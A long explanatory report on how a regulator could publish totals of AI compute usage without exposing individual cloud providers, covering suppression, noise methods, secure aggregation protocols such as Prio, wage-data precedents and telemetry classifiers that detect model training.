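These extra gaps add up. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) uses suppression for its Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages, which covers more than 10 million business locations. The bureau withholds about 60% of the roughly 3.6 million statistics in its tables, according to *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (Webb, Protivash and colleagues, 2025). Even so, the method protects only against an attacker who uses linear algebra on the published tables and has no outside information. Webb and colleagues also note that 54 bodies, mostly states, own parts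 of this data and may each publish their own tables. Combining one state's release with the federal one could undo the protection of another state's figures. National regulators that each published totals for the same international cloud companies would face the same problem.

Outside information is especially worrying for compute, because analysts estimate the size of data centres from power use and satellite images. Suppose provider B could estimate the combined usage of C, D, E and F to within 10%, or 35 million hours. B could then work out A's usage to within 9%, even though the national total passed the test at 15%.

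Suppression also removes the figures that a regulator of advanced AI most wants to publish. Heim and Egan's regional totals are meant to reveal unusual activity, but the rule suppresses the total for any region where one company accounts for nearly all the activity. Readers can also infer from the gap in the table that a dominant company is there.

### Facility returns in the European Union

The European Union protects the data it collects on data-centre energy by coarsening it. Its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive and Commission regulation 2024/1364 require most data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report every year to a European database. This threshold is half the one in the EIA's proposed American survey. Operators report each facility's energy and water use, among other things. The public sees totals for each country and the whole Union, while the regulation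 requires the Commission and national governments to keep the figures for individual facilities confidential.

This arrangement protects operators' returns by law and protects the published figures by adding them together. Adding them together works well when a country has dozens of operators of similar size, but if one operator runs most of the capacity, the national total is close to that operator's own figure, even if the database is secure. A compute regulator that copied the scheme would need to apply a test such as the p% rule before publishing each country's total, and combine the countries whose totals failed.

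### Multiplying by a random factor

The US Census Bureau used a different method, multiplicative noise, for County Business Patterns, an annual series on employment and payroll by industry and place. In the basic version, the agency draws a random factor somewhat above or below one for each business location and multiplies that location's figures by it before adding up the totals. Beckom, Caruso and Sexton note in *Differential Privacy for Economic Statistics* that the bureau applied the noise only to amounts such as payroll and left the number of locations exact.

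Suppose the regulator multiplies each provider's hours by either 0.9 or 1.1, chosen by coin toss. Provider A's 400 million hours become 360 or 440 million. The errors partly cancel in the national total, leaving an error with a standard deviation of 51 million hours, or 5%. They barely cancel in the region with usage of 90, 6 and 4 million hours, where the total is off by about 9 million, or 9%. The noise is therefore proportionally largest where one company dominates, which is where the p% rule would have withheld the total.

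The method comes with no formal guarantee. If the regulator keeps the same factors every month, the published figures reveal A's exact growth rate in any region where A is the only company. If it draws new factors each month, a rival can average out the noise. A fixed percentage also works poorly for some companies. Webb and colleagues give the example of an ice-cream shop with three employees, where knowing that the number is between 2.7 and 3.3 reveals it exactly. They also cite an evaluation of multiplicative noise that found too little protection for small cells and significant distortion in large totals.

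### Letting the guarantee weaken with size

Researchers have since tried to keep a mathematical guarantee while accepting that it must be weaker for large companies. Seeman, Sexton and colleagues (2023), in *Privately Answering Queries on Skewed Data via Per Record Differential Privacy*, replace the single privacy parameter with a policy function P. For any possible record r, P(r) is the most privacy that a company with that record can lose. The agency publishes the function, so each company can look up its own loss, but nobody else can, because that would require knowing the company's data. A method M satisfies the definition if, for any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ only by the record r,

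D_α(M(D₁) ‖ M(D₂)) ≤ α × P(r) for every α > 1

D_α is the Rényi divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. A larger α gives more weight to the results where they differ most. If P is the same for every record, this is an established variant of differential privacy that suits Gaussian noise.

The regulator can meet the definition by splitting each large company into pieces and adding enough noise to hide one piece. A company split into k pieces then loses up to k² times as much privacy as a company left whole. In the invented market, the regulator might use pieces of 50 million hours and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 50 million hours. Provider F stays whole and has a privacy loss of 0.5, while Provider A becomes eight pieces and has a loss of 32, which is 64 times as much. The 95% margin on the total is ±98 million hours, without clipping any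 company's hours.

A loss of 32 means the published total could make it obvious whether A is in the data, but everyone knows that A exists. Even a rival who knew the other five providers' exact figures could only estimate A's usage to within about 98 million hours, or a quarter of the true figure, and A might be content with that.

Seeman and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with extreme outliers. The median error was 10%, and fewer than 1% of records lost more privacy than the minimum. They also tested it on synthetic County Business Patterns data, using only cells with at least 100 business locations. With ordinary differential privacy and clipping, the errors for employment and payroll were far too large at all three caps they tried. The errors were far smaller with splitting.

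A compute regulator would worry about much smaller cells than that. Beckom and colleagues, two of whom worked at the Census Bureau, give the example of three workplaces with 75, 150 and 30,000 employees. Noise with a standard deviation of 22 might change the true total of 30,225 to, say, 30,200. That much noise obscures the sizes of the two small workplaces, but it is only 0.07% of the largest one's workforce. The researchers conclude that very large establishments would not be adequately protected.

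Their payroll figures, from simulated data on nearly 8 million establishments, show how hard it is to balance privacy and accuracy. At one noise level, the noise in a typical cell was 4% of the published figure, but for about 983,000 establishments the noise was less than a tenth of their own payroll. Ten times as much noise reduced that number to about 103,000 but raised the noise in a typical cell to 44% of the published figure.

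### Slowing the loss

Splitting gives very large companies weak protection because the privacy loss grows with the square of their size. A company split into 1,000 pieces has a million times the privacy loss of a company kept in one piece. In *Slowly Scaling Per-Record Differential Privacy*, Finley, Caruso and colleagues (2025) keep the same definition but look for methods whose policy function grows far more slowly with size.

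One approach is to transform the total before adding noise. The agency takes the logarithm of the total plus a constant a, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and then reverses the transformation. For a company that contributes x, the loss is

P = (ln(x + a) − ln(a))² / 2σ²

With a = 1 and σ = 2, a workplace with 5 employees has a loss of 0.4 and one with 10,000 employees has a loss of 10.6. This shrinks the gap from a factor of a million to about 26. But adding noise to the logarithm of a total multiplies the total by a random factor, so the error grows with the total. At these settings, which only illustrate the formula, the published figure would have a standard deviation of about seven times the true total.

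Beckom and colleagues apply the same idea to their three workplaces with gentler settings. The noise on the total of 30,225 rises from 22 employees to 3,130. The workplace with 30,000 employees now has an uncertainty of about 10%, and so does the total. When one company makes up nearly all of a cell, the cell's error is nearly the same as the company's uncertainty. The relative error is smaller in a national total, where noise equal to 10% of provider A's usage is only 4% of the invented market's total.

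The other approach leaves the total unchanged and draws the noise from a distribution with fatter tails than the Gaussian. Very large errors are then less rare, so a result far from the true total reveals less about whether a large company is missing.

Finley and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated sample of 323,402 business locations in 1,095 groups, each covering one industry in one county. They set the noise so that the methods had the same standard deviation for a total the size of the median location. At least three-quarters of the logarithm method's results were off by more than 10% in every size class of group. The fat-tailed noise was about as accurate as Gaussian noise, and its relative error fell as the groups grew.

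It also greatly reduced the worst losses. The largest location in the sample has 19,589 employees. At the paper's settings, its loss is about 58 with the slowest-growing alternative and about 96 million with Gaussian noise. For fat-tailed noise, the loss is directly equivalent to an ε. An ε of 58 is far too high for the guarantee to mean much, so the largest companies would have to rely on the size of the noise itself. The method is better suited to data in which the big companies are tens of times larger than the small ones than to data in which they are thousands of times larger. The six providers differ in size by a factor of ten, whereas a large customer in the invented market is 1,500 times the size of an average small one.

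### Protecting the figure instead of the company's presence

Webb and colleagues object to the whole per-record approach on political grounds, because officials may find it hard to defend giving some companies strictly weaker guarantees than others. They also think it protects the wrong information, since rivals want a company's precise figures. An agency has little reason to hide whether a business is in the data, because businesses advertise their existence.

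Their framework therefore surrounds each company's true value with an interval of values that should be hard to tell apart. The agency chooses a function ψ and a distance γ, and two values x and y count as close if

|ψ(x) − ψ(y)| ≤ γ

The recommended choice for ψ is the square root. With γ = 0.5, a shop with 3 employees gets an interval of 1.5 to 5, while a resort with 36,000 gets 35,810 to 36,190. Larger companies get wider intervals, but the width is a smaller percentage of their headcount. The stated reason for this choice is that it matches what outsiders can find out anyway, because large companies often publish rounded figures about themselves.

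A second parameter, μ, sets how hard it must be to distinguish two values in the same interval. This must be at least as hard as deciding, from a single draw, whether a bell curve with a standard deviation of one is centred at zero or at μ. At μ = 1, a rival who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm can detect the difference at most 26% of the time.

The regulator could measure the six providers' usage in millions of hours and set γ and μ to 1. The table compares the resulting intervals with the losses from splitting providers into pieces of 50 million hours.

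| Provider | Usage (million hours) | Privacy loss from splitting, relative to F | Protected interval with the square root (million hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 64 | 361–441 |
| B | 250 | 25 | 219–283 |
| C | 150 | 9 | 127–175 |
| D | 100 | 4 | 81–121 |
| E | 60 | 4 | 46–76 |
| F | 40 | 1 | 28–54 |

To meet this guarantee, the regulator can take the square root of the total, add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of γ/μ, square the result and correct for bias. The 95% margin on the total of 1,000 million hours is about ±124 million. Ordinary differential privacy at the provider level needed ±1,500 million at ε = 1, although it gave a much stronger guarantee. Provider A's interval is only about 10% either way, and the protection weakens with each new total. After twelve monthly totals, μ grows to about 3.5. If A's usage stayed constant, a rival with the same 5% risk of a false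 alarm might then distinguish 400 million hours from 441 million up to 97% of the time.

Webb and colleagues had access to confidential employment data for a US state they could not name. When jobs were grouped by industry, the figures for all but the smallest groups were within 3% of the true ones. The square-root method put the state's total employment 6,198 jobs too low. A second method, which bases the noise on an upper estimate for the largest workplace in each group, put it 118 jobs too low. Its median county total was 11 jobs too low, but its average county error was about 4,300, so at least one county must have been very far off.

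These results came with weaker privacy. The overall μ was 2.28, which raises the rival's maximum success rate from 26% to 74%. The second method also helps most where no single workplace dominates, as in a whole state's workforce, and would help less in a market of six providers.

### What the American order leaves available

The Commerce Department's order of 4 June 2026 bars the Census Bureau from using any of these kinds of noise in what it publishes. The order defines noise infusion as adding random values to entries in a dataset, and the bureau takes this to include swapping records and creating synthetic data. The bureau can therefore no longer use multiplicative noise in County Business Patterns, or replace it with the per-record methods that its staff helped develop. It said in August that it was exploring alternatives.

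The order lets the agencies withhold a figure only if the law prohibits coarsening it or if coarsening would "substantially defeat the accuracy or usability" of the product. The Department of Commerce names accurate and objective information as its primary objective. It also notes that the two agencies' confidentiality laws call for different levels of protection, and it requires each agency's director to have the law evaluated separately for every product.

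For a single total from a handful of companies, the department's preference for coarsening is reasonable. A rounded figure is accurate to the precision it states, whereas a noisy one may be far off, and readers can't tell in which direction. The critics' case is stronger for detailed tables. The Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) argues that the order will bring less privacy, less usable data, or both. Johnson and Bowen's *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* says that it moves disclosure review closer to the standards of the 1980 census, which the Census Bureau itself had called insufficient after simulating attacks on them. Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) criticizes the department for putting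 the order into effect immediately, without public comment, and for overriding the agencies' technical expertise.

Some of the predicted losses have begun to appear. In August, Census officials conceded that the rule would make it impossible to publish some data, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*. By September, the bureau had indefinitely delayed the 2025 one-year results of the American Community Survey, its large annual household survey (Quinterno 2026, *Federal Policy Will Limit the Public Data Available to NC Communities*). The bureau expects to finish adapting that survey to the order by 2029. Among its business statistics, the Quarterly Financial Report will go back to suppression.

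The order still lets these agencies use noise in some cases. Data that they share with each other or with the BLS under certain laws does not count as published. The Census Bureau also says that its employees may use other methods in working papers and journal articles, as long as they state that the views are their own. The BLS is part of the Department of Labor, so it can still adopt the framework that Webb and colleagues tested on its data.

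The order leaves BIS and NIST, which are also part of the Commerce Department, free to use noise, but its policy section states that "any use of noise infusion is inconsistent with the Department's policies". Its effect on them is therefore more political than legal. If BIS wanted to publish a noisy total of compute, it would have to defend a method that its own department has rejected in general terms.

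## Adding up company reports without collecting them

Providers may object to handing over their records, whatever the regulator promises to publish, because a government database can leak and a court can order officials to open it. Cryptographic methods let the regulator learn the industry's total without revealing any company's figure to anyone, including the regulator. Engineers call this federated analytics, which means computing statistics from data held by many devices or organisations without gathering the data in one place. Talwar, McMillan and colleagues (2023) give telemetry collection as an example in *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis*.

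### Splitting a figure into random shares

In additive secret sharing, each provider splits its figure into random numbers that add up to it, and sends each number to a different server. Suppose the regulator runs one server and an independent auditor runs another. All sums wrap round at 10,000, as hours wrap round at 12 on a clock, so 10,040 counts as 40. Provider F used 40 million accelerator-hours. It picks 7,312 at random for the regulator and sends the auditor 2,728, because 7,312 + 2,728 = 10,040. The other five providers do the same:

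| Provider | True figure (million hours) | Share sent to the regulator | Share sent to the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 6,183 | 4,217 |
| B | 250 | 9,041 | 1,209 |
| C | 150 | 2,775 | 7,375 |
| D | 100 | 8,529 | 1,571 |
| E | 60 | 3,906 | 6,154 |
| F | 40 | 7,312 | 2,728 |
| Sum after wrapping | 1,000 | 7,746 | 3,254 |

Each server adds up the shares it has received. One gets 7,746 and the other gets 3,254. Neither sum reveals anything on its own, but together they make 11,000, which wraps around to the true total of 1,000.

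The regulator learns nothing about F from the number 7,312. If F had used 400 million hours instead of 40 million, the auditor's share would have been 3,088 instead of 2,728, and the regulator cannot see that share. Every possible figure for F matches exactly one value of the missing share, and all those values are equally likely, so extra computing power doesn't help. With more servers, each provider makes more shares, and someone who holds all but one of a provider's shares still learns nothing about its figure.

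*Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) starts from this scheme and suggests who might run the servers. A company could share the job with an outside auditor or a non-profit. A multinational could put its servers in different countries, so that police who seized the machines in one country could not reconstruct anyone's data. This might also reassure foreign customers of American cloud companies.

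### One server and masks that cancel

Secret sharing needs at least two servers that don't collude. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that needs only one server. In this method, designed at Google for mobile phones, every pair of participants agrees on a secret random number called a mask. One participant adds the mask to its figure and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel in the sum.

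In an example with only providers D, E and F, the three used 100, 60 and 40 million hours. D and E agree on the mask 4,821, D and F on 7,350, and E and F on 1,966. Each provider wraps its result at 10,000 before sending it. D adds both its masks to 100 and sends 2,271. E subtracts 4,821 from 60, adds 1,966 and sends 7,205. F subtracts both its masks from 40 and sends 724. The server adds the three numbers and gets 10,200, which wraps to the correct total of 200.

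If F's report never arrives, the masks it shares with the other participants don't cancel, and the server gets 9,476 instead of 160. Phones often lose their connection, so Bonawitz and colleagues have each phone give the others encrypted pieces of its masks, which a large enough group can use to rebuild them. But a server could then falsely announce that F had dropped out, obtain F's masks from the others and remove them from 724 to reveal F's report. Each participant therefore adds another mask of its own. The others will help the server remove either that mask or the pairwise ones, but never both for the same participant.

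This protection requires more than half of the participants to finish if the server follows the protocol. If the server misreports who dropped out and can also read some participants' memory, four-fifths must finish, which means five out of six providers. *LightSecAgg* (2021) summarises the trade-off for this type of protocol: with N participants, it can tolerate D dropouts and T colluding participants as long as N − D is greater than T.

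Much of this machinery is unnecessary for large companies. *FederBoost* (2020) assumes that its participants are organisations that will not drop out midway, which simplifies the protocol considerably. A regulator could set a deadline and wait for a late provider. It also would not need later refinements such as SecAgg+, in which each participant shares masks with only some of the others. According to *DisAgg* (2026), that cuts the server's work from roughly N² to N log N, where N is the number of participants. The saving matters for thousands of phones, but six providers form only 15 pairs.

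### Proving that a figure is in range

Servers that cannot read a report also cannot check whether its value is plausible. If provider A submits 9,700 instead of 400 in the scheme that wraps at 10,000, its report counts as −300, and the industry total is 300 million hours instead of 1,000 million.

Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh designed Prio to stop this. Each participant proves to the servers that its figure lies in an allowed range, without revealing the figure. A provider writes its usage in binary and sends shares of every digit as well as shares of the usage itself. Nine binary digits cover 0 to 511 million hours. The servers then have to confirm that

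x = β₀ + 2β₁ + 4β₂ + … + 256β₈, and β × (β − 1) = 0 for every digit β

Here x is the usage. The condition on β holds only if the digit is 0 or 1. The servers can check the addition easily, because each can add its own shares and multiply them by known constants. Checking β × (β − 1) is harder, because it multiplies two hidden numbers.

The provider therefore does the nine multiplications itself and encodes them in three polynomials. The polynomial f passes through the left-hand number in each multiplication and g through the right-hand number. The third, h, is f × g, so it passes through the nine results. The provider sends shares of h, and each server works out its shares of f and g from what it already holds. If the provider has lied about any result, h differs from f × g. Two different polynomials can agree at only a limited number of points, so the servers exchange a few short messages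 to compare h with f × g at a random point.

If a check uses M multiplications and its arithmetic wraps at a prime p, a false proof passes with probability at most (2M + 1)/p. Prio's prototype uses an 87-bit prime in most of its tests, so for a check with nine multiplications the probability is below one in 10²⁴.

Range proofs also enforce the cap on each contribution that differential privacy depends on. The servers cannot clip figures they cannot see, but a range proof lets them reject any report above the cap. It does not show that the report is true, so provider A could still claim 40 million hours instead of 400 million.

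The proofs take little compute. On five servers in the United States and Europe, Prio ran 5.7 times slower than a system with no privacy protection, while a system using conventional proofs ran 267 times slower. Either could handle six reports a month, but the difference would matter if every customer or chip reported separately.

Prio protects privacy as long as one server is honest, but it guarantees a correct result only if all of them are. A server can change the total by any amount by altering its own sum. If an industry association ran one of the two servers, it could reduce the reported total without detection. This is hard to fix because, as Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh explain, a system of s servers that gives correct results despite k faulty ones can protect privacy against at most s − k − 1 servers. A two-server system that tolerated one faulty server therefore couldn't protect privacy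 against either server.

### A standard in progress

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, is working on a common protocol for such systems. *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026) specifies the cryptography, including Prio3, a faster descendant of Prio. *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026) specifies how the reports are sent. The latest versions of both documents, from August and October, were still drafts.

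The protocol uses two servers, called aggregators, and a collector that receives the result. A compute regulator could act as the collector while two other bodies run the aggregators. Those bodies would learn neither the individual reports nor the total. The aggregators count each report at most once and refuse to release a total based on too few reports. Geoghegan and colleagues set no minimum because it depends on the application. They designed the protocol for a large set of participants, and six companies would be a small one.

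They warn that if both aggregators store unencrypted shares with the same cloud company, that company can reconstruct every report. This risk is especially relevant to compute monitoring because Amazon, Microsoft and Google would be among the companies reporting, and a regulator and an auditor might well both rent storage from one of them. At least one aggregator would have to run on machines that no reporting company controls.

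### What the total gives away

Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh state the guarantee for a statistic f computed from private figures x₁ to xₙ. An attacker who controls any number of participants and all but one of the servers learns nothing about the honest participants' figures except what f(x₁, …, xₙ) reveals. The proof uses simulation to show that someone who knew only the attacker's own data and the result could fabricate messages that look just like the ones the attacker saw. The real messages therefore contain no further information about the honest participants.

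The result can reveal a great deal without breaking the guarantee. Suppose provider F leaves the scheme and the total falls from 1,000 to 960 million hours, with nothing else changed. Anyone who sees both totals can work out that F used 40 million. The regulator could also reveal this by accident if F reports late and it releases one total without F and another with it. In practice, the other providers' usage would also change. If it grew by 2%, the total would fall by only 21 million hours, and a reader who ignored the growth would underestimate F's usage by almost half. But if provider A left, the same growth would do little to hide its usage of 400 million.

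Participants can learn more from the total than outsiders can because they know their own figures. Provider A can subtract its 400 million hours from the total and learn that its rivals together used 600 million. If A shares its figure with B, the two can learn that the other four used 350 million. If five providers collude, they can work out the sixth's figure exactly, however good the cryptography is.

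A company could also create colluders. If a provider registered four subsidiaries as separate reporters, it could subtract all their figures from the total, and their reports would count toward any required minimum. Geoghegan and colleagues describe this kind of attack and suggest checking the identity of each participant. That is easier with cloud companies than with phones, provided the regulator counts companies with the same owner as one.

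Requiring at least six reports would stop the regulator from releasing the total of 960 million after F left. But it would leave the regulator with no total until another provider joined, and it would not prevent A's subtraction.

### Making noise together

Noise can blur these subtractions. Hiding a whole provider in the strict sense would take too much noise for the total to remain useful, so suppose the providers accept protection that weakens with size, and each published total includes Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 50 million hours. If F leaves, the published total falls by 40 million on average, but the difference between the two noisy totals has a standard deviation of 71 million. F's departure is therefore hard to detect, though A's would still be obvious.

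If the regulator added this noise, it would see the exact total first. To prevent this, each provider can add a small random amount to its figure before splitting it into shares. Talwar and colleagues describe a version where each contributor adds Gaussian noise with a fraction of the required variance. With six providers the fraction is one-sixth, so each adds noise with a standard deviation of about 20 million hours. The combined noise has a standard deviation of 50 million hours, so the result is as accurate as if a trusted regulator had added the noise once, and nobody sees the exact total.

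However, each provider knows its own noise and can subtract it from the total. To keep the intended protection against c colluding providers, the noise from the other 6 − c must be enough on its own. The standard deviation of the total noise then grows by a factor of √(6/(6 − c)).

| Who adds the noise | When the intended protection holds | 95% margin on the total (million hours) |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted regulator, once | The regulator is honest | ±98 |
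| Six providers | No provider subtracts its own noise | ±98 |
| Six providers | One provider subtracts its own noise | ±107 |
| Six providers | Three providers collude | ±139 |
| Six providers | Five providers collude | ±240 |
| Two servers, each adding the full amount | One server is honest, however many providers collude | ±139 |

Guarding against collusion requires a lot of extra noise because there are so few providers. If 5,000 customers reported for themselves, guarding against 500 colluders would increase the noise by only 5%.

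Geoghegan and colleagues suggest having the servers add the noise as a simple option. Because the reports are whole numbers, they propose the two-sided geometric distribution, a whole-number version of Laplace noise. For six companies, server noise is probably better than noise added by the providers, because the protection doesn't depend on how rivals behave towards one another. It also keeps the range proofs simple. When providers add the noise themselves, the proof has to cover usage plus noise, so the allowed range must be wider, and a provider could choose its "random" amount to push the total up or down.

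Protecting individual customers requires much less noise. If no customer uses more than one provider and each customer's usage is capped at 1 million hours, then at ε = 1 the noise from two servers has a standard deviation of 2.0 million hours, compared with 1.4 million for a trusted regulator.

### Adding inside a protected chip

A trusted execution environment could compute the sum with far less cryptography. Each provider would encrypt its report so that only the protected area of one particular chip could read it. Before sending it, the provider would check the chip's proof that it was running the agreed program. The program would decrypt the reports, add them up, and release only the total.

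Bluemke and colleagues note that homomorphic encryption, which computes directly on encrypted data, needs heavy computation even for simple tasks. Secure multi-party computation, which includes secret sharing and masks, needs less computation but more messages between the parties.

The protected chip is also more flexible, because its program can read the individual figures. It could apply the p% rule, which requires the two largest contributions as well as the total. It could identify a customer that rents from three providers and clip its combined usage. It could also round the total before anyone saw the exact value, or add the noise only once, which would keep the margin at ±98 million hours instead of ±139 million. General multi-party computation could do all this too, but more slowly than a protocol limited to sums.

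In exchange, everyone has to trust the company that made the chip. With secret sharing, an attacker has to corrupt every server, whereas a single flaw in a protected chip could expose all six reports. Talwar and colleagues preferred to build on Prio, partly because researchers have repeatedly attacked such hardware and partly because they considered it hard to scale, adapt and maintain. The chip maker should not be one of the reporting companies, but several large providers design their own chips.

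The chip becomes attractive when the regulator needs a more complicated calculation than a sum, such as matching customers across providers. Speed is no reason to choose it for a monthly sum of six numbers.

### Wages in Boston

In the best-established example of companies adding up secret figures, the Boston Women's Workforce Council measures gender and racial wage gaps among employers in Greater Boston every two years. *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities*, by Lapets, Jansen and colleagues (2018), reports that such data are hard to collect because they are sensitive and because the organisations involved often lack technical skills and infrastructure.

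Boston University built a system to deal with both. *Secure Multi-Party Computation for Analytics Deployed as a Lightweight Web Application*, by Lapets, Volgushev and colleagues, describes a web application that needs little expertise and no special equipment. An employer enters its payroll data, and the software splits the data into pieces and masks them with random numbers, according to Boston University's *The Boston Women’s Workforce Council Finds a 30% Decline* (2023). The council sees only combined results. Its *Ensuring Secure and Private Data Analysis* explains that employers report on full-time staff in job categories similar to those they already use for federal returns.

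By the time of the 2017 report, more than 225 companies had joined the effort, and 114 employers had contributed data on about 167,000 employees (Boston Women's Workforce Council, 2018). The 2021 round covered about 156,000 workers, roughly 14% of the area's workforce (Boston Women's Workforce Council, *BWWC 2021 Annual Report Data*, 2021). The gender gap among participating companies then narrowed from 21 cents on the dollar in 2023 to 12 cents in 2025 (Boston University, *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows*, 2026). Part of that change could come from a different mix of employers, which is hard to check when nobody can see each company's figures.

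Massachusetts has since used the technology for reports that the law requires. In *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts Track, and Work to Close, Wage Gaps*, Boston University says that companies can comply by submitting their data to a system that shows researchers and officials only aggregates. This is the most useful precedent for a compute regulator because it shows that companies can meet a legal duty to report without revealing their own figures to the government.

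### Cyber losses and bank loans

A project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) came closer to the size of the compute market, with six large companies in its pilot. De Castro, Lo and colleagues described the system, SCRAM (Secure Cyber Risk Aggregation and Measurement), in 2020. Companies rarely admit what a cyberattack cost them, so there is little evidence on which defences are worth paying for. In SCRAM, the companies jointly created an encryption key, and each kept one part of the secret needed for decryption. A server added up their encrypted data, and the companies could decrypt the result only by acting together.

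The pilot measured how widely the six companies had adopted 171 security measures. It also linked the losses from 49 incidents to the defences that had failed. Decrypting any result requires every company's part of the key, so each company has a veto. That suits volunteers, but a regulator could not let a provider block the total.

Banks treat their positions as trade secrets, but regulators need to know when many banks hold similar positions. In *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* (2012), Abbe, Khandani and Lo proposed using multi-party computation to calculate totals, correlations and concentration indexes from banks' risk exposures without a trusted third party. They illustrated the design with numerical examples but did not deploy it among banks.

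A compute regulator would also be interested in a concentration index. The standard one adds up the squares of the companies' market shares, which gives 0.26 for the six invented providers. Prio can compute it if each provider submits its usage and the square of its usage, with a proof that the second number is the square of the first. The regulator then divides the sum of the squares by the square of the total usage.

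But every extra statistic reveals more. In the region where three providers use 90, 6 and 4 million hours, the total is 100 and the sum of the squares is 8,152. The smallest provider can subtract its own 4 and 16, which leaves 96 and 8,136 for its two rivals. Only 90 and 6 fit, so it learns both rivals' figures without breaking any encryption.

### From these cases to compute

The method would also be practical for compute providers, since they are few, have capable technical staff and already keep billing records. A monthly sum needs little computing power, and the regulator can wait for everyone to report. Like the Boston employers, the providers would need common categories, including an agreed peak speed for each chip if they report operations instead of hours. They would also have to check their entries carefully. If provider F typed 400 instead of 40, the entry would still pass a range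 proof, and no official could spot the mistake by looking at the reports.

Compute reporting would differ from Boston's mainly in how unequal the companies are and how often they report. An average across 156,000 workers reveals little about most employers, but provider A alone accounts for 40% of the invented market, so a total would reveal more about it. Boston publishes every two years, while monthly compute totals would give rivals 24 chances in the same period to compare one result with the next. Boston's employers also volunteered to measure a problem they had promised to work on. A provider whose figures might lead to regulation has more reason to understate them.

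No AI company appears to have taken part in a public pilot that adds up compute figures. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes the nearest trial, which protected a model and test questions instead. The non-profit OpenMined worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute to test the model inside a trusted execution environment, which hid the model from the institute and the questions from Anthropic. Both sides had to approve the code. The evaluation took less than two hours after setup. The partners used GPT-2, an old public model, and a public set of biology questions, so neither side risked exposing a real secret.

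That trial involved one company and one government body, which were not commercial rivals, whereas calculating a compute total requires several competitors to take part at once. Regulators in different countries would each hold records on the same few cloud companies. A better model for them may be OpenMined's work with the national statistical agencies of the United States, Canada and Italy on joint analyses of their data.

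## Telling AI training from other work by hardware readings

Companies can't give a regulator the industry's total training compute, even with a good method for adding up confidential figures, unless each provider knows which of its workloads are training. Bills don't show this, and a provider normally can't read its customers' code. Customers could declare what they run, but someone would have to check the declarations. Telemetry could provide a check, because hardware behaves differently when it is training models, serving users or doing non-AI computing.

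### Why training leaves a different trace

A language model answers a request by running a forward pass, a calculation that turns the input text into a prediction. A training step starts with a forward pass and adds two stages. The backward pass works out how to change the model's weights, the numbers it learns, to improve the prediction, and the optimizer update then changes them. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) note in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training uses about three times as much energy as answering requests for the same amount of text.

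This ratio alone does not identify training, because a chip serving more text can use just as much energy. The timing of the stages is more informative. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found that training stands out most during the optimizer update. The chip then probably spends most of its time moving data to and from memory, so its power draw dips briefly. Training also fills memory differently, because the chip must store intermediate results for the backward pass.

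In a large training run, many chips calculate at the same time and then exchange results before starting the next step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) draws on published measurements in which this cycle repeats about once a second and power drops by about 30% during each exchange. The exchanges also produce bursts of network traffic. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that this traffic stays on the cluster's internal network, so a provider can measure it but somebody watching the building's internet connection cannot. Outsiders also learn little from the size of the electricity supply, because a site with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts, much like other large electricity users.

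Serving a model has two phases. Reading the prompt takes heavy computation, while the speed of writing the answer depends mainly on memory. In *Minos*, Jain, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recorded an AMD chip running an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and saw about one second of the first phase followed by about two seconds of the second. A busy service handles many requests at once, and the mix changes at every step, so its power draw fluctuates irregularly.

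Non-AI work varies more widely. Jain and colleagues also recorded a materials-science program that used the chip for only one step of its calculation and left it almost idle between bursts.

### From readings to a label

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses nine readings that all recent Nvidia chips report. These readings cover how busy the cores and memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and data traffic to and from the rest of the server. Software records them once a second without measurably slowing the workload.

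The software cuts the record into short windows (for example, 30 seconds) and reduces each one to 166 summary numbers called features. These include averages, spreads and measures of rhythm, such as how closely the power draw at one moment resembles the draw a few seconds earlier.

A random forest then estimates the probability that the window shows training. It combines the outputs of 400 decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, learned from labeled examples. The operator decides how high the probability must be to raise a flag. A provider that wants to avoid falsely accusing customers would set a higher threshold than a regulator that wants to catch all training.

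For practical use, Rahman and Tajdari split the decision between two forests. The first separates AI from other work, and the second separates training from serving. The second uses patterns over time rather than absolute levels of power and memory, which differ between chip models.

A simpler test, based on the ratio of calculation to memory traffic, would not have worked. The researchers ran 286 configurations of non-training AI work on an H100, and 101 of them had ratios in the range characteristic of training.

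### What the experiments found

Rahman and Tajdari collected 1,404 runs of 162 workloads on nine Nvidia chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200 used in data centres. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were serving and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. The classifier labelled 98.2% of windows correctly. It recognised 98.9% of training (its recall) and mislabelled 3.06% of other work as training (its false-positive rate).

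These rates come from runs the classifier had not seen, although it may have seen other runs of the same workload. When the researchers withheld every run of an ordinary workload, accuracy averaged 97.6%. Accuracy falls further when someone disguises training, to between 43% and 87% for the hardest unfamiliar cases.

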